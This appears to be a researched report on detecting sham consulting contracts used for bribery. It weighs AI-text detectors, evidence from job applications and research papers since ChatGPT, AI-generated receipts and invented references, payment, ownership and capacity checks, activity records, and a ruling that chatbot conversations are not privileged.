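Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an organisation should first decide how many false alarms it can accept, which they call a policy cap. At a strict cap of one false alarm per 200 human texts, only the commercial detector Pangram qualified without losing accuracy. By contrast, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief on the same study, reports that an open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human texts. The study covered reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés,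 and only the résumés are business documents.

All three commercial detectors in the study also lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. Invoice descriptions are often shorter than that, so detectors are of little use for invoices and are better suited to the consultant's report.

Newer tests have mostly confirmed the good results on longer texts. The research organisation Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing and on text from language models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the human writing was 495 passages from before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Each detector missed at most 0.7% of plain machine text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200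 texts from newer models, including GPT-5.3.

With no false alarms in 495 passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and with none in 200, about 1.5%. In a much larger test, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used general-purpose language models as detectors and also found false-positive rates near zero on 9,687 human-written English documents. One of these models cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram, so a compliance department could afford to screen every consultant's report.

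These results are for text that nobody tried to disguise, and deliberate evasion can make detection much less reliable. A more ordinary complication is that people and models often write together. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on summaries of academic articles, some as published and some lightly edited by a model.

| Human-written summary | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
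|---|---|---|
| Published 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Published 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Published 2013–2015, then lightly edited by a model | 64% | 38% |
| Published 2023–2025, then lightly edited by a model | 80% | 49% |

The flags on recent summaries may be correct, because some of the writers probably used models. The lightly edited summaries are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether a consultant did the work, because the detectors often flagged them even though the ideas and findings came from people.

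It isn't clear how a detector should label human text that a model has edited. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any such text as AI prose, though its lightest edits change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI only when the editing passes a threshold. Some detectors also offer a "mixed" verdict, but treating it as an accusation is risky. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

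A consulting report is likely to mix different kinds of text. Several people may write it, a translator may rework it, and half its pages may be tables or standard disclaimers. Most of the tests above used continuous prose such as essays, blogs and news, mainly in English, whereas Raytheon's studies were in Arabic. Before relying on a detector, a company should try it on its own consultants' reports from before November 2022. The detector should flag almost none of them.

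### Why "written by a model" does not mean "sham"

Even a perfect detector could establish only that a model wrote a report, which is weak evidence of a sham if many genuine reports are also machine-written. Suppose models write 90% of sham reports and 60% of genuine ones. These figures are invented, but the second is plausible for a profession that produces so much text. A finding of machine authorship would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise the probability that a file is sham from 2% to 3.0%. Better detection couldn't improve on that, because so many honest consultants would also be using models.

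Finding that a person wrote the report is somewhat more informative, since with the same figures such a report has only a 0.5% chance of being a sham. But a reviewer who relied on this would have cleared Raytheon's studies, because a human expert wrote them. If honest consultants came to use models as often as sham consultants do, neither finding would help the reviewer distinguish sham reports from honest ones.

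Evidence that a model wrote the text is useful when it conflicts with something the consultant has claimed or agreed to. A contract may forbid the use of models. An invoice may charge for 300 hours of an analyst's drafting, and the client can then reasonably ask what the analyst did. An honest consultant should be able to produce interview notes, calculations or earlier versions, and may have spent the hours on research and used a model only for the final text.

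The date on a report offers the best test. Employees at BCG falsified past work. If somebody did the same today and used a chatbot to write a report dated 2019, a detector could expose it, because hardly anyone used a model to write consulting reports then. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdated model-written reports and 0.5% of genuine old ones. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 180, far above that of any sign in the earlier worked example. The reviewer would still need to rule out a later translation or an edited copy, for instance by asking for the e-mail that first delivered the report.

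## Field observation where fluent machine text has spread

Experiments can measure what a model's text contains, but not how readers adjust once they expect such text everywhere. Employers, journal editors and expense departments have had to adjust since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and researchers have measured some of the results. There is hardly anything to measure yet for sham consulting itself.

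### No bribery case so far

No publicly known bribery or false-invoicing case seems to include proof that a language model wrote the sham consultant's papers. A thorough search of court records in several countries might still find such a case.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody uses language models to write sham consulting paperwork, because bribery takes years to become public. Raytheon's payments for the air defence studies and BCG's payments in Angola ended in 2017, and US authorities published both cases in 2024. At that pace, a scheme that ended in 2023 would come out in about 2030. Even then, prosecutors might not ask how the consultant produced the text, since showing that a model wrote it would add little to the proof that nobody did the work.

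Counting cases by how officials describe them would also be misleading. *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Debevoise, discusses charges that the US Department of Justice presented as AI-enabled fraud. But the alleged conduct was conventional, consisting of sham round-trip transactions, in which money goes out and comes back looking like revenue, and false statements about customers and contracts.

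### Job applications

The best-measured parallel is the job application letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each letter responded to the particular job. A letter pasted almost unchanged from one of the worker's other applications got no credit for responding to the job, so the score roughly measures how little boilerplate a letter contains.

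Freelancer.com also recorded how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post. Employers couldn't see this time. The table compares applications from before ChatGPT's release with those from after March 26, 2024. The second and third rows cover only hired workers.

| What went with a better letter or more time | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a much better letter (one standard deviation) | $25.67 | $14.85 |
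| Extra chance of finishing the job with five stars, for a letter scoring three points higher | 5 percentage points | None |
| Extra chance of finishing with five stars, for twice the time spent on the application | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

The letter lost its value as evidence, while the record of the worker's time kept nearly all of its value. This is about as close as existing data come to directly comparing a textual sign with a trace of real activity. The later figures rest on only 1,659 completed or abandoned jobs, but even allowing for chance, a letter three points better was probably worth no more than about 1.5 percentage points.

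Employers were still willing to pay something for a tailored letter after it had stopped predicting good work. They may have valued the letter for another reason, or their beliefs may have been out of date. Reviewers of consulting files get less feedback than employers, so their beliefs will probably stay out of date longer.

The letters' scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, and letters written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Readers could therefore still rank the letters from generic to specific, but the ranking no longer predicted who would do the job well. Some consultants' reports will likewise still look much better than others, and a compliance department could mistakenly rely on that difference.

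Time spent, in the third row, also calls for caution. It was informative partly because nobody was judging workers by it. If employers started using it, workers could leave the job post open without reading it. Bank transfers and gate records are harder to fake.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. One reason is that more able workers tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to judge by.

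Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers did on the same website, Freelancer.com. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click, without telling employers who had used it. Cui and colleagues followed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months, and measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between letter and job post.

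After the launch, the link between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the worker weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers gave less credit for tailoring even to people who hadn't used the tool, although some of those people may have used ChatGPT instead. Similarly, once readers expect fluent and specific reports from everyone, an honest consultant who spent weeks on a report could benefit less from writing it well.

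Employers adjusted within the first month, and those who had recently hired in the same trades adjusted more. They also relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise reviews by earlier customers. The link between reputation and being contacted grew by 22%. Employers had moved from text that applicants supplied to reviews that applicants couldn't write themselves. This was probably sensible, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Takilant and Raytheon's Qatari consultancy would have looked poor on such a measure, but so would an honest firm in its first year.

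Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires or in job completion. This is consistent with the simulation, since employers could hire the same number of people but choose worse ones. But worse workers should eventually finish fewer jobs, and in Galdin and Silbert's data the completion rate also stayed at 99% of its earlier level. Models may have helped weaker programmers finish, or the letters may never have mattered as much to the outcome as the simulation implies. The evidence that letters became uninformative is considerably stronger than the evidence that this harmed employers.

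Before ChatGPT, a Freelancer letter also took an average of about a minute and a half to write. A consulting report could take weeks, so writing one was a much larger obstacle. The potential loss is therefore larger for consulting reports, if somebody was reading them.

### Research papers

Scientific papers are closer to consulting reports in length and subject matter. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They estimated from the words in each abstract whether a model had helped to write it. They then calculated the writing's complexity from sentence and word length, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper.

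More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of a language model's help, but with a lower chance among papers that did. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in the scores that expert reviewers gave to 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024.

This result is stronger than the one for job letters, because the sign reversed rather than just fading. But a reader can use the reversal only after working out which papers a model helped to write. Otherwise, the two patterns are mixed together and partly cancel out. Detectors could separate some of the papers, but they are less reliable on those that people and models wrote together.

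Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that models made the science worse. Researchers with weaker results may have used models more. The method also misses researchers who heavily edit the model's text, and they may be more careful. Publication is a rough measure of quality, because preprints from 2023 and 2024 had at most 18 months to get through review. Most of these researchers were honest, so the study is about weak work that sounds impressive. Such work is common in consulting too, but a sham consultant's file describes work that nobody did.

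The volume of text grew as well. Researchers who started using models posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the archive, than similar researchers who didn't. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. But compliance departments will probably see the same number of sham contracts, with more paperwork attached to each, because every contract needs a budget and a manager's approval, which a model can't supply.

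Before language models were common, companies that sold fake scientific papers often ran copied text through software that replaced words with synonyms, so that plagiarism checkers wouldn't recognise it. The software also replaced technical terms, turning "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", for example. In 2021, the computer scientists Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov described papers containing these substitutions, which they named "tortured phrases". A program that searches for them has since flagged thousands of papers.

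A tortured phrase was an excellent sign of a fake paper because hardly any honest author would write one. But such phrases came from a particular tool, and a language model can reword the same passage while leaving the technical terms alone. The phrases still expose older papers but are unlikely to expose many new ones. Nobody seems to have counted how many fakes now escape for this reason. Investigators of research fraud also look for images that appear in unrelated papers, irrelevant citations, and groups of authors and editors who repeatedly appear together. Several of these checks compare many papers, so rewriting one paper doesn't defeat them.

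### Receipts and invoices

Among business documents, fake expense receipts have the most detailed counts. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reported figures from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. In March 2025, none of the fake receipts AppZen caught came from an AI tool. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, put the share at about 14% of fraudulent documents that September in *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025). By mid-May 2026 it had reached 70.8%. Most of the earlier fakes came from online templates.

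These are shares of the fakes AppZen caught, so they don't show whether fraud has increased or whether more of it succeeds. The absolute numbers are small. AppZen found 1,471 AI-made receipts, worth $148,143 in total, from 745 employees at 174 companies. Business2Community's *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* reports that these receipts averaged about $100, compared with $182 for template fakes, and that half were for $32 or less. AppZen's chief technology officer said fakes remain an extremely small percentage of all receipts, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*.

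Survey results are far more alarming. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* reports that 40% of US workers admitted making a fake receipt with AI. Of all US respondents, 19% said they had invented a purchase, 15% had inflated one, and 6% had replaced a lost receipt for a real purchase. Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* puts the UK figure at 29%. Atomik Research surveyed 1,000 people online in each country in May 2026. Emburse sells expense software and says AI-powered detection is the only effective defence.

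The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 40% of the staff at AppZen's 174 companies had submitted such receipts and AppZen had caught them all, those companies would have fewer than 1,900 employees between them, or about eleven each. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* calls AppZen's product an enterprise platform, so its customers are surely much larger. Either AppZen misses nearly all the fakes or the survey greatly overstates them. Overstatement seems more likely, because both companies would benefit from a high number and only Emburse reports one. A more trustworthy finding is that people who were already faking receipts took up AI tools within about a year.

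Sham consultants may have changed their methods as quickly as receipt forgers, but checks for forged receipts won't catch their invoices, because those invoices really do come from the consultant named on them.

That also limits one of the remedies in ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026). Ian Pay, who heads ICAEW's work on data analytics, recommends e-invoicing, in which the supplier's system sends the invoice directly to the customer's. He says this would essentially eradicate the risk of AI-generated fake invoices. It should help a company that receives invoices from impostors, but a sham consultant is an approved supplier, so e-invoicing would deliver the consultant's false invoice like any other.

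In the same article, Arun Chauhan, the founder of the law firm Tenet Law, describes a finance team that questions an invoice because it has no record of anyone ordering the work. Within ten minutes, he says, a fraudster could use AI to produce an e-mail thread in which the two sides agree the price. This matters because e-mails did much to prove the schemes at VimpelCom and Raytheon, although investigators there relied on messages that participants had really sent. If a thread arrives as an attachment, the company can look for the same messages on its own mail server.

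That search won't help if an employee is part of the scheme. The employee and the consultant can exchange real, correctly dated messages about work that isn't being done, and a model can make the discussion technically convincing. But they would have to send the messages while the work was supposedly under way, because a message sent today won't appear on the server under last year's date.

### Invented references in genuine consulting reports

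Models also add faults that were rare before. Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the price of a $290,000 report for the Australian government (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The consulting assignment was genuine, but the report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A researcher who read it noticed the errors.

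A similar problem seems to have occurred with a $1.6 million Deloitte report in Canada, according to the technology blog remio, though a blog is a weak source for the details. The blog's cynical explanation for why such errors get through is that a government pays for a famous firm's name so that it can blame the experts if a plan fails, and the contents hardly matter. Such clients exist, and they make it harder to tell neglect in honest consulting from the deliberate neglect in a sham.

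In a US court case described in a client alert from the law firm Paul Hastings, a whistleblower's paid expert submitted a report containing invented testimony attributed to a representative of CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare health programme. The whistleblower's side admitted that it should have reviewed the report more carefully, but said the statement was substantively correct and so "never jumped out as being a fabrication". The government moved to dismiss the case before the court decided what to do about the report.

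Invented references could become a new sign of a sham report, since a sham consultant has even less reason to check a draft than a busy honest one, but the sign would probably be weak. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 2% of reports are shams, and that 20% of sham reports and 5% of genuine ones contain at least one false reference. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and finding a false reference raises the probability that a report is a sham from 2% to only 7.5%. The ratio could be even lower, because a sham report that nobody intends to read may contain no references at all.

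The court case also complicates the idea that specific claims give investigators something to disprove. A paid expert in a real dispute submitted something very similar to an invented interview. Such an interview in a consultant's report would justify a call to the person quoted, and it would look like strong evidence that the consultant never did the work, but an investigator would need to know whether the rest of the work exists before concluding that.

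Problems in the Australian report were also easier to detect than they would be in a sham consultant's report. The government had published it, so a specialist with no stake in the contract could look up the references. A report on how to win a licence normally stays inside the company that paid for it.

### When the payer's own staff want the papers to pass

The employers on Freelancer.com wanted to find good workers, and most journal editors want good papers. In a bribery scheme, the manager who first reads the consultant's report may already know that it is worthless. He isn't using the writing to judge anything, so he has no reason to learn that polished writing now takes little effort. He therefore can't be expected to make the quick adjustment that Cui and colleagues observed.

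A manager who is involved in the sham, as at VimpelCom, accepts bad text as well as good. Better text therefore matters only when the file reaches someone who isn't involved, such as an auditor or a compliance officer. These readers are more like the employers and editors in the studies, which suggest that auditors and compliance officers should give polish less weight than they used to.

Even readers outside the scheme may not act on what they notice. In Medius' *87% of Finance Professionals Have Ignored Fraudulent Expenses, Reimbursements, or Claims* (2026), a survey of 2,386 finance executives, 87% said they had ignored a small claim they believed was fraudulent. Medius sells invoice-processing software, and overlooking a taxi fare differs greatly from overlooking a $2 million contract. Still, these executives already believed the claims were false when they let them through, so more convincing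 documents would not have changed the outcome.

A US indictment unsealed on November 5, 2026 includes an example of an uninvolved second reader stopping an allegedly fraudulent payment. Prosecutors allege that three men and their accomplices stole about $129 million by using AI to imitate chief executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, and by posing as real lawyers. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* reports that in October 2024 they persuaded an employee of a New York investment bank to authorise a payment of about $2.85 million, which the bank's back office stopped before the money left. The three men are presumed innocent, and the alleged crime is theft by outsiders.

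It isn't clear what made the back office suspicious, and the prosecutors list six other organisations where nobody stopped the transfer. But staff can easily check for this kind of theft by phoning the real chief executive, who will tell them there is no such deal. With a sham consultant, they would phone the manager who ordered the work, and he will confirm that the invoice is correct.

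## Tests of payment, capacity and activity checks

Flow and substance checks don't depend on the manager who ordered the work, because they use information from sources outside his control, such as a bank, a company registry or a hotel. They are probably stronger than reading the paperwork, but there is surprisingly little data on how well they work. The likelihood ratio of 25 for the payment sign in the earlier worked example was invented.

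### Red flags in World Bank contracts

Kenny and Musatova (2010), in *'Red flags of corruption' in world bank projects*, searched the documents of water and sanitation projects for 13 commonly accepted warning signs. Almost every contract had at least one. Potentially tainted contracts did not have notably more than the comparison contracts, and when several warning signs appeared in the same contract, this seemed to be largely by chance.

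A reviewer who opened an inquiry at the first flag would therefore have had a false-alarm rate close to 100%. This can happen even if each flag is fairly uncommon, especially when the checklist is long. If 13 flags each appear independently in 20% of honest contracts, about 95% of honest contracts will have at least one.

The study has serious limits. An earlier abstract, *‘red Flags of Corruption’ in World Bank Projects*, describes the sample as small and semi-random, with two projects publicly linked to allegations of corruption. Allegations can be wrong, and some comparison contracts may have involved undetected corruption. Either error would make the two groups look more alike than they were. The contracts were also for infrastructure, so the result doesn't show that an offshore account is useless as a warning sign in a consulting file. Kenny and Musatova accept that some specific flags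 can be powerful, and their evidence is against counting flags without considering what each one means.

A suggested alternative is to check supplier concentration, meaning how much of the work goes to the same few suppliers. In a very small sample, it seemed to be related to problem projects. A company could calculate what share of each manager's consulting budget goes to one payee. A high share would often be innocent, since managers go back to consultants they trust. The check might also miss a scheme with a single large payment.

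### What a company can learn from its own payments

The paying company knows the amount, the date, the name on the invoice and the account that received the money. It can use these details and the contract to run several checks without asking anyone's permission.

The simplest payment check compares the country of the account with the countries where the consultant is based and where the work took place. International account numbers begin with a country code, so software can do this for every payment. A mismatch may be innocent, because some consultants distrust their local banks and some large firms collect all their fees in one country. It helps to look at when the account details changed and who requested the change. A foreign account added two days before a large payment, at the request of the company's own manager, needs a better explanation than one the consultant has used for ten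 years. The check will not detect a consultant who receives the fee in an ordinary local account and sends the bribe on from there.

To check timing, the reviewer lists the dates of the agreement, the official's decision, the deliverable, the invoice and the payment together. A payment that follows the decision more closely than it follows the work is suspicious, especially if the company rarely pays the consultant. The chance that some payment falls within a week of any given contract award is about 50% if the consultant is paid monthly, but about 4% if the consultant is paid once a year.

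An honest agent who earns a commission for winning a contract also gets paid just after the award, so with success fees the date of the agreement is more informative than the date of payment. An agreement signed after the award can't have helped to win it, and the company's mail server should show when the first draft went out.

The fee check compares the price with what other consultants charge for similar work. How well it works depends on how widely honest fees vary. If honest fees for a certain kind of study average $100,000 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $30,000, a reviewer who queries anything above $160,000 will flag about 2.3% of them. If sham fees vary as much but average $200,000, the reviewer will flag 91% of them, a likelihood ratio of 40. If sham fees average only $110,000, the reviewer will flag 4.8%, and the ratio falls to about 2.

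Small mark-ups may be common where corruption involves real work. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites a 2015 study which found that country-level corruption risks raised road prices in low- and middle-income countries by 7% to 11%. Road building is very different from consulting, but mark-ups this small can pass a price check and still cost a great deal in total.

Unlike a road builder, a sham consultant does no work and has almost no costs, so he can charge a normal fee and pass most of it to the official. The fee check therefore catches bribes that are large compared with a normal fee, as at VimpelCom. It also needs a normal fee for comparison, and introductions to officials have no standard price.

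Splitting a fee can keep each invoice under the limit above which a senior manager must approve it. The reviewer totals a year's payments by consultant, then by bank account in case two consultants share one. Several invoices just under the limit are a reason to check whether each one matches a separate piece of work. They are weak evidence of fee splitting, since an honest manager may also set a monthly retainer to stay under the limit.

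No false-alarm rate seems to be available for any of these checks in consulting files, so a company would have to estimate its own. It could run each check on several years of payments to consultants whose work it knows to be real and count how many payments the check flags.

### Where the money goes next

A company's view ends at the account it paid. The bribe, if there is one, comes later.

| Question | Paying company | Consultant's bank | Investigating authority |
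|---|---|---|---|
| Which account received the fee? | Knows | Knows | Can ask either |
| Who controls that account? | Has what the consultant declared | Has identity papers and signatories | Can obtain the bank's file |
| Where did the money go next? | Usually can't see | Sees the next transfer | Can follow it, one bank at a time |
| Who finally benefited? | Can't see | Usually can't see | May find out |

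A contract clause that lets a company inspect the consultant's books can help, but only if somebody uses it. The consultant also keeps those books, so a payment to a second sham consultant would appear in them as a subcontractor's fee, with an invoice to support it.

A more telling test for the consultant's bank is whether the account merely passes money along. A working consultancy pays for wages, rent, tax and travel. An account that receives $500,000 and sends $450,000 to another company within three days looks unlike a working consultancy's. But a consultant who hires a subcontractor produces the same pattern, as does a sole trader who moves the fee into savings.

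These innocent cases matter because the bank has so many of them. As an invented example, suppose a bank has 100,000 consultants' accounts, 100 of which carry bribes, and a rule for spotting pass-through accounts flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. The rule produces 80 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, or about 25 false alerts for each correct one. When the base rate is this low, most alerts can be false even with a likelihood ratio of 40. The bank also doesn't have the contract or the report, so it can't easily tell which alerts are correct.

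An authority can combine the two views. It can order a bank in its own country to hand over statements, use them to find the next account, and repeat the process. If the next account is abroad, the authority usually has to ask the other country for help, and it can't write the following request until it knows which bank to name. With four foreign accounts in a row and nine months for each answer, the tracing takes three years. Tracing is also harder if the consultant's account receives honest income too, or if he paid the official in advance from other money, because the company's payment and the bribe may not match in amount or date.

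A reviewer who can't trace the money can still ask who owns the company that received it. The usual method is to take the shareholders from the registry, look up the owners of any shareholder that is itself a company, and multiply the percentages along the chain. An official who holds 40% of a company that owns half of the consultancy has an indirect stake of 20%. Many ownership rules require disclosure only for stakes of 25% or more, so a form could correctly omit him although he receives a fifth of the profit. The percentages also don't show control by other means, such as a relative holding the shares on the official's behalf. The reviewer then has to ask who signs for the bank account, who gives the instructions and who receives the dividends.

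A recent US fraud case involved hidden control of a shell company, though not bribery or consulting. GWG Holdings sold bonds to thousands of small investors before going bankrupt in 2022. In May 2026 a jury convicted its former chairman, Bradley Heppner, of fraud and of making false statements to auditors. According to *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026), the charges concerned more than $150 million that he extracted from GWG through the shell company. In October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal.

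Beneficient (2026), a financial company that Heppner founded, says the trial established that he had fabricated a debt to an entity "now known to be controlled by" him. Beneficient wants to escape that debt, so its account isn't neutral. If its account is right, checking that the payments matched the loan papers would have shown nothing wrong, and the useful check was to find out who controlled the lender.

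### Whether the consultant could do the work

To check capacity, the reviewer compares the consultant's incorporation date with the contract date, looks for employees in payroll or social security records, visits the premises, and calls earlier clients. Finding those clients independently is better than using telephone numbers the consultant supplies.

Several of these signs tend to occur together in honest firms too, so it is easy to overestimate their combined weight. Suppose 60% of sham consultants and 15% of genuine ones are under two years old, a ratio of 4, and 70% of sham consultants and 20% of genuine ones have no employees, a ratio of 3.5. Multiplying the ratios gives 14, which would raise the probability that a file is sham from 2% to 22%. This is too high because new firms often have no employees. If 80% of the new sham firms and 60% of the new genuine ones have none, both signs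 appear in 48% of sham files and 9% of genuine files. The true ratio is then about 5.3, and the probability rises only to about 10%.

Hours are a better test where the consultant names the people who will do the work. The reviewer adds up the hours promised for each person and compares the total with a working year of perhaps 1,700 hours. Someone promised for 900 hours on each of three contracts in the same year can't have worked them all. A client with only one of the three contracts wouldn't notice the problem, so the check works best for public bodies and large companies that buy repeatedly from the same firm.

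The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the EU's financial interests, is investigating an unnamed large international consultancy. EPPO's *Italy* (2026), a press release of 29 January, describes at least 15 contracts for help with managing EU funds, worth about €15 million in total. The Region of Lombardy, in northern Italy, awarded and paid for them between 2018 and 2025. Eight managers and employees are under investigation for bid rigging and procurement fraud, not bribery. These are allegations, and EPPO stresses that everyone involved is presumed innocent unless an Italian court finds otherwise.

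The contracts required teams with particular skills and seniority. According to EPPO, the firm met this requirement by listing senior professionals who did none of the work or spent a negligible number of hours on it. To get paid, it allegedly sent the region periodic reports that contained only general information and falsely showed every listed person as having done the assigned work.

This firm would presumably have passed an ordinary capacity check, because it was large and established and the senior people on its lists really existed. The question was whether those people had worked on these contracts, which a check on the firm's size or history can't show. Even if the allegation is true, junior staff may have done useful work while the region paid for senior staff, which would not make the firm a sham consultant.

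The reports are the closest thing in this case to a warning sign in the text. If the allegation is true, vague reports secured payment for years, so their vagueness alone didn't stop the scheme. A language model could have made them more specific, but investigators could then have asked the people named about their tasks. EPPO doesn't say what evidence showed that the seniors hadn't worked, or whether the reports helped to start the inquiry.

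An obvious first step would be to ask the region's staff which consultants they had met or corresponded with. The firm's internal records could also show which client it charged for each senior person's time. Low senior hours become evidence when the contract promised more hours and the reports claimed them. They aren't suspicious on their own, because senior consultants on honest projects often do little more than review the juniors' work.

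EPPO asked a judge in Milan to bar the firm from further contracts with the region. The firm has paid €3 million into an escrow account, where a neutral party holds the money. The account is to total €6.8 million, the amount the firm had already received for these contracts. Paying into escrow is not an admission of guilt.

In October 2024, EPPO had already announced searches at the offices of another suspect, a consultant who had won 18 EU-funded projects advising Lombardy on how to use EU money (EPPO, 2024). Those allegations also involved the team of consultants behind the projects. EPPO's January release doesn't connect the two inquiries.

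### Records of meetings, drafts and use

Activity checks look for corroborating activity, and who keeps the record matters more than how detailed it is.

| Record | Who keeps it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timesheets, minutes and activity reports | The consultant or the manager | A model can write a year's worth quickly |
| Drafts with dates | The consultant, sometimes also a cloud provider | Dates on the consultant's own copies are easy to get wrong or change |
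| Time an e-mail arrived | The company's mail server | Proves delivery, not the work described |
| Hotel, airline and visitor records | Outsiders | Outsiders delete old records, and the trip may have had another purpose |
| Recollections of people at the meetings | Those people | Memory fades, and an official may be part of the scheme |
| Log of who opened the report | The company's IT department | Honest reports also go unread |

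Timesheets and minutes now have little value without outside corroboration, but an investigator can still check the claims in them. If 32 of the 40 meetings in a file are invented, three meetings chosen at random will all be real less than 1% of the time. If only eight are invented, a random check of three meetings will miss them all about half the time, and a check of ten will miss them about 8% of the time. Small samples are therefore much better at exposing a consultant who did almost nothing than one who padded real work.

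File metadata is information that software stores with a document, such as its author, creation date and last edit. If a report is dated March but its file was created the following January, the discrepancy needs explaining. But copying a file, converting it or moving it to a new computer can change these fields without any dishonesty, and people can also edit them deliberately. Lexi Addington and a colleague at the advisory firm Stout warn in an article that AI tools can produce convincing records while stripping or altering the metadata that would point to fabrication. Metadata is most useful when a third party holds a copy. For example, a cloud provider's version history can show whether a report's text was added gradually over six weeks or pasted in all at once. A single paste may still be innocent, because the consultant may have drafted the report in another program.

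Addington recommends confirming records directly with vendors, watching the export of data from accounting systems, and interviewing witnesses earlier. Her opening hypothetical is a file of clean invoices that the vendor never issued. Vendor confirmation would expose those invoices, but a sham consultant would confirm his own. Watching the export stops anyone from altering data on its way to the investigator, but it doesn't detect a false receipt that a manager entered two years earlier.

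Interviews seem more useful when they take place early, before the consultant knows which documents the company has. The investigator can then compare his account with them. A consultant who did the work should be able to say whom he disagreed with, which data he couldn't get and why the conclusions changed between drafts. Someone who has only read a fluent report can repeat its contents but will have trouble inventing a history for work that never took place. A well-prepared liar may manage it, and a genuine consultant may have forgotten a project from five years ago, so the investigator should put the same questions to the people the consultant names.

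The last check is whether anyone used the deliverable. An investigator can look for decisions that cite it, figures from it in the client's plans, or questions the client sent back to the consultant. A question about something on page 30 is decent evidence that someone read the report and expected real work. A lack of any use is much less informative, because companies ignore many of the honest reports they commission.

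### Why missing records prove less than surviving ones

Some real work, such as advice by telephone, leaves few records, and hotels and airlines don't keep all of theirs forever. A small calculation shows that the loss of old records has an uneven effect.

Suppose a search soon after a claimed visit finds an outside record for 90% of real visits and for 5% of invented ones, where the record belongs to some other trip. Finding a record is 18 times as likely if the visit was real, and finding none is 9.5 times as likely if it was invented. If outsiders later delete two thirds of their records at random, a search finds a record for 30% of real visits and about 1.7% of invented ones. Finding a record is still 18 times as likely if the visit was real, but finding none is only 1.4 times as likely if it was invented.

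Time mostly protects the sham consultant, although an honest one who still has a boarding pass can use it to nearly full benefit. Before treating a missing record as evidence, an investigator can check whether other records from the same period survive. For example, a missing hotel booking counts against the consultant if the hotel can find the booking of another guest known to have stayed that week, but it is worthless as evidence if the hotel can't find that one either.

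When advice was supposedly given orally, the client is the main witness, which is a problem if the client's manager is a suspect. Telephone records can show that calls took place, but not what the callers discussed. The investigator may have to rely on checks of the consultant's capacity, its ownership and the payments, and ask why the company paid a large fee for advice that nobody wrote down.

### Chatbot records as evidence

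Requests to a chatbot are also traces of activity, and prosecutors have begun to obtain them. The defendant in the ruling that attracted the most attention, *United States v. Heppner* (2026), was the same GWG chairman. FBI agents who searched his home in November 2025 seized documents and devices, including about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. His lawyers argued that the exchanges were confidential, but Judge Jed Rakoff rejected this in February 2026 and allowed prosecutors to inspect them.

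Heppner relied on attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, and that Heppner hadn't sought legal advice from Claude. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, and Rakoff held that it didn't apply because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. He added that the argument for privilege might have been stronger if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

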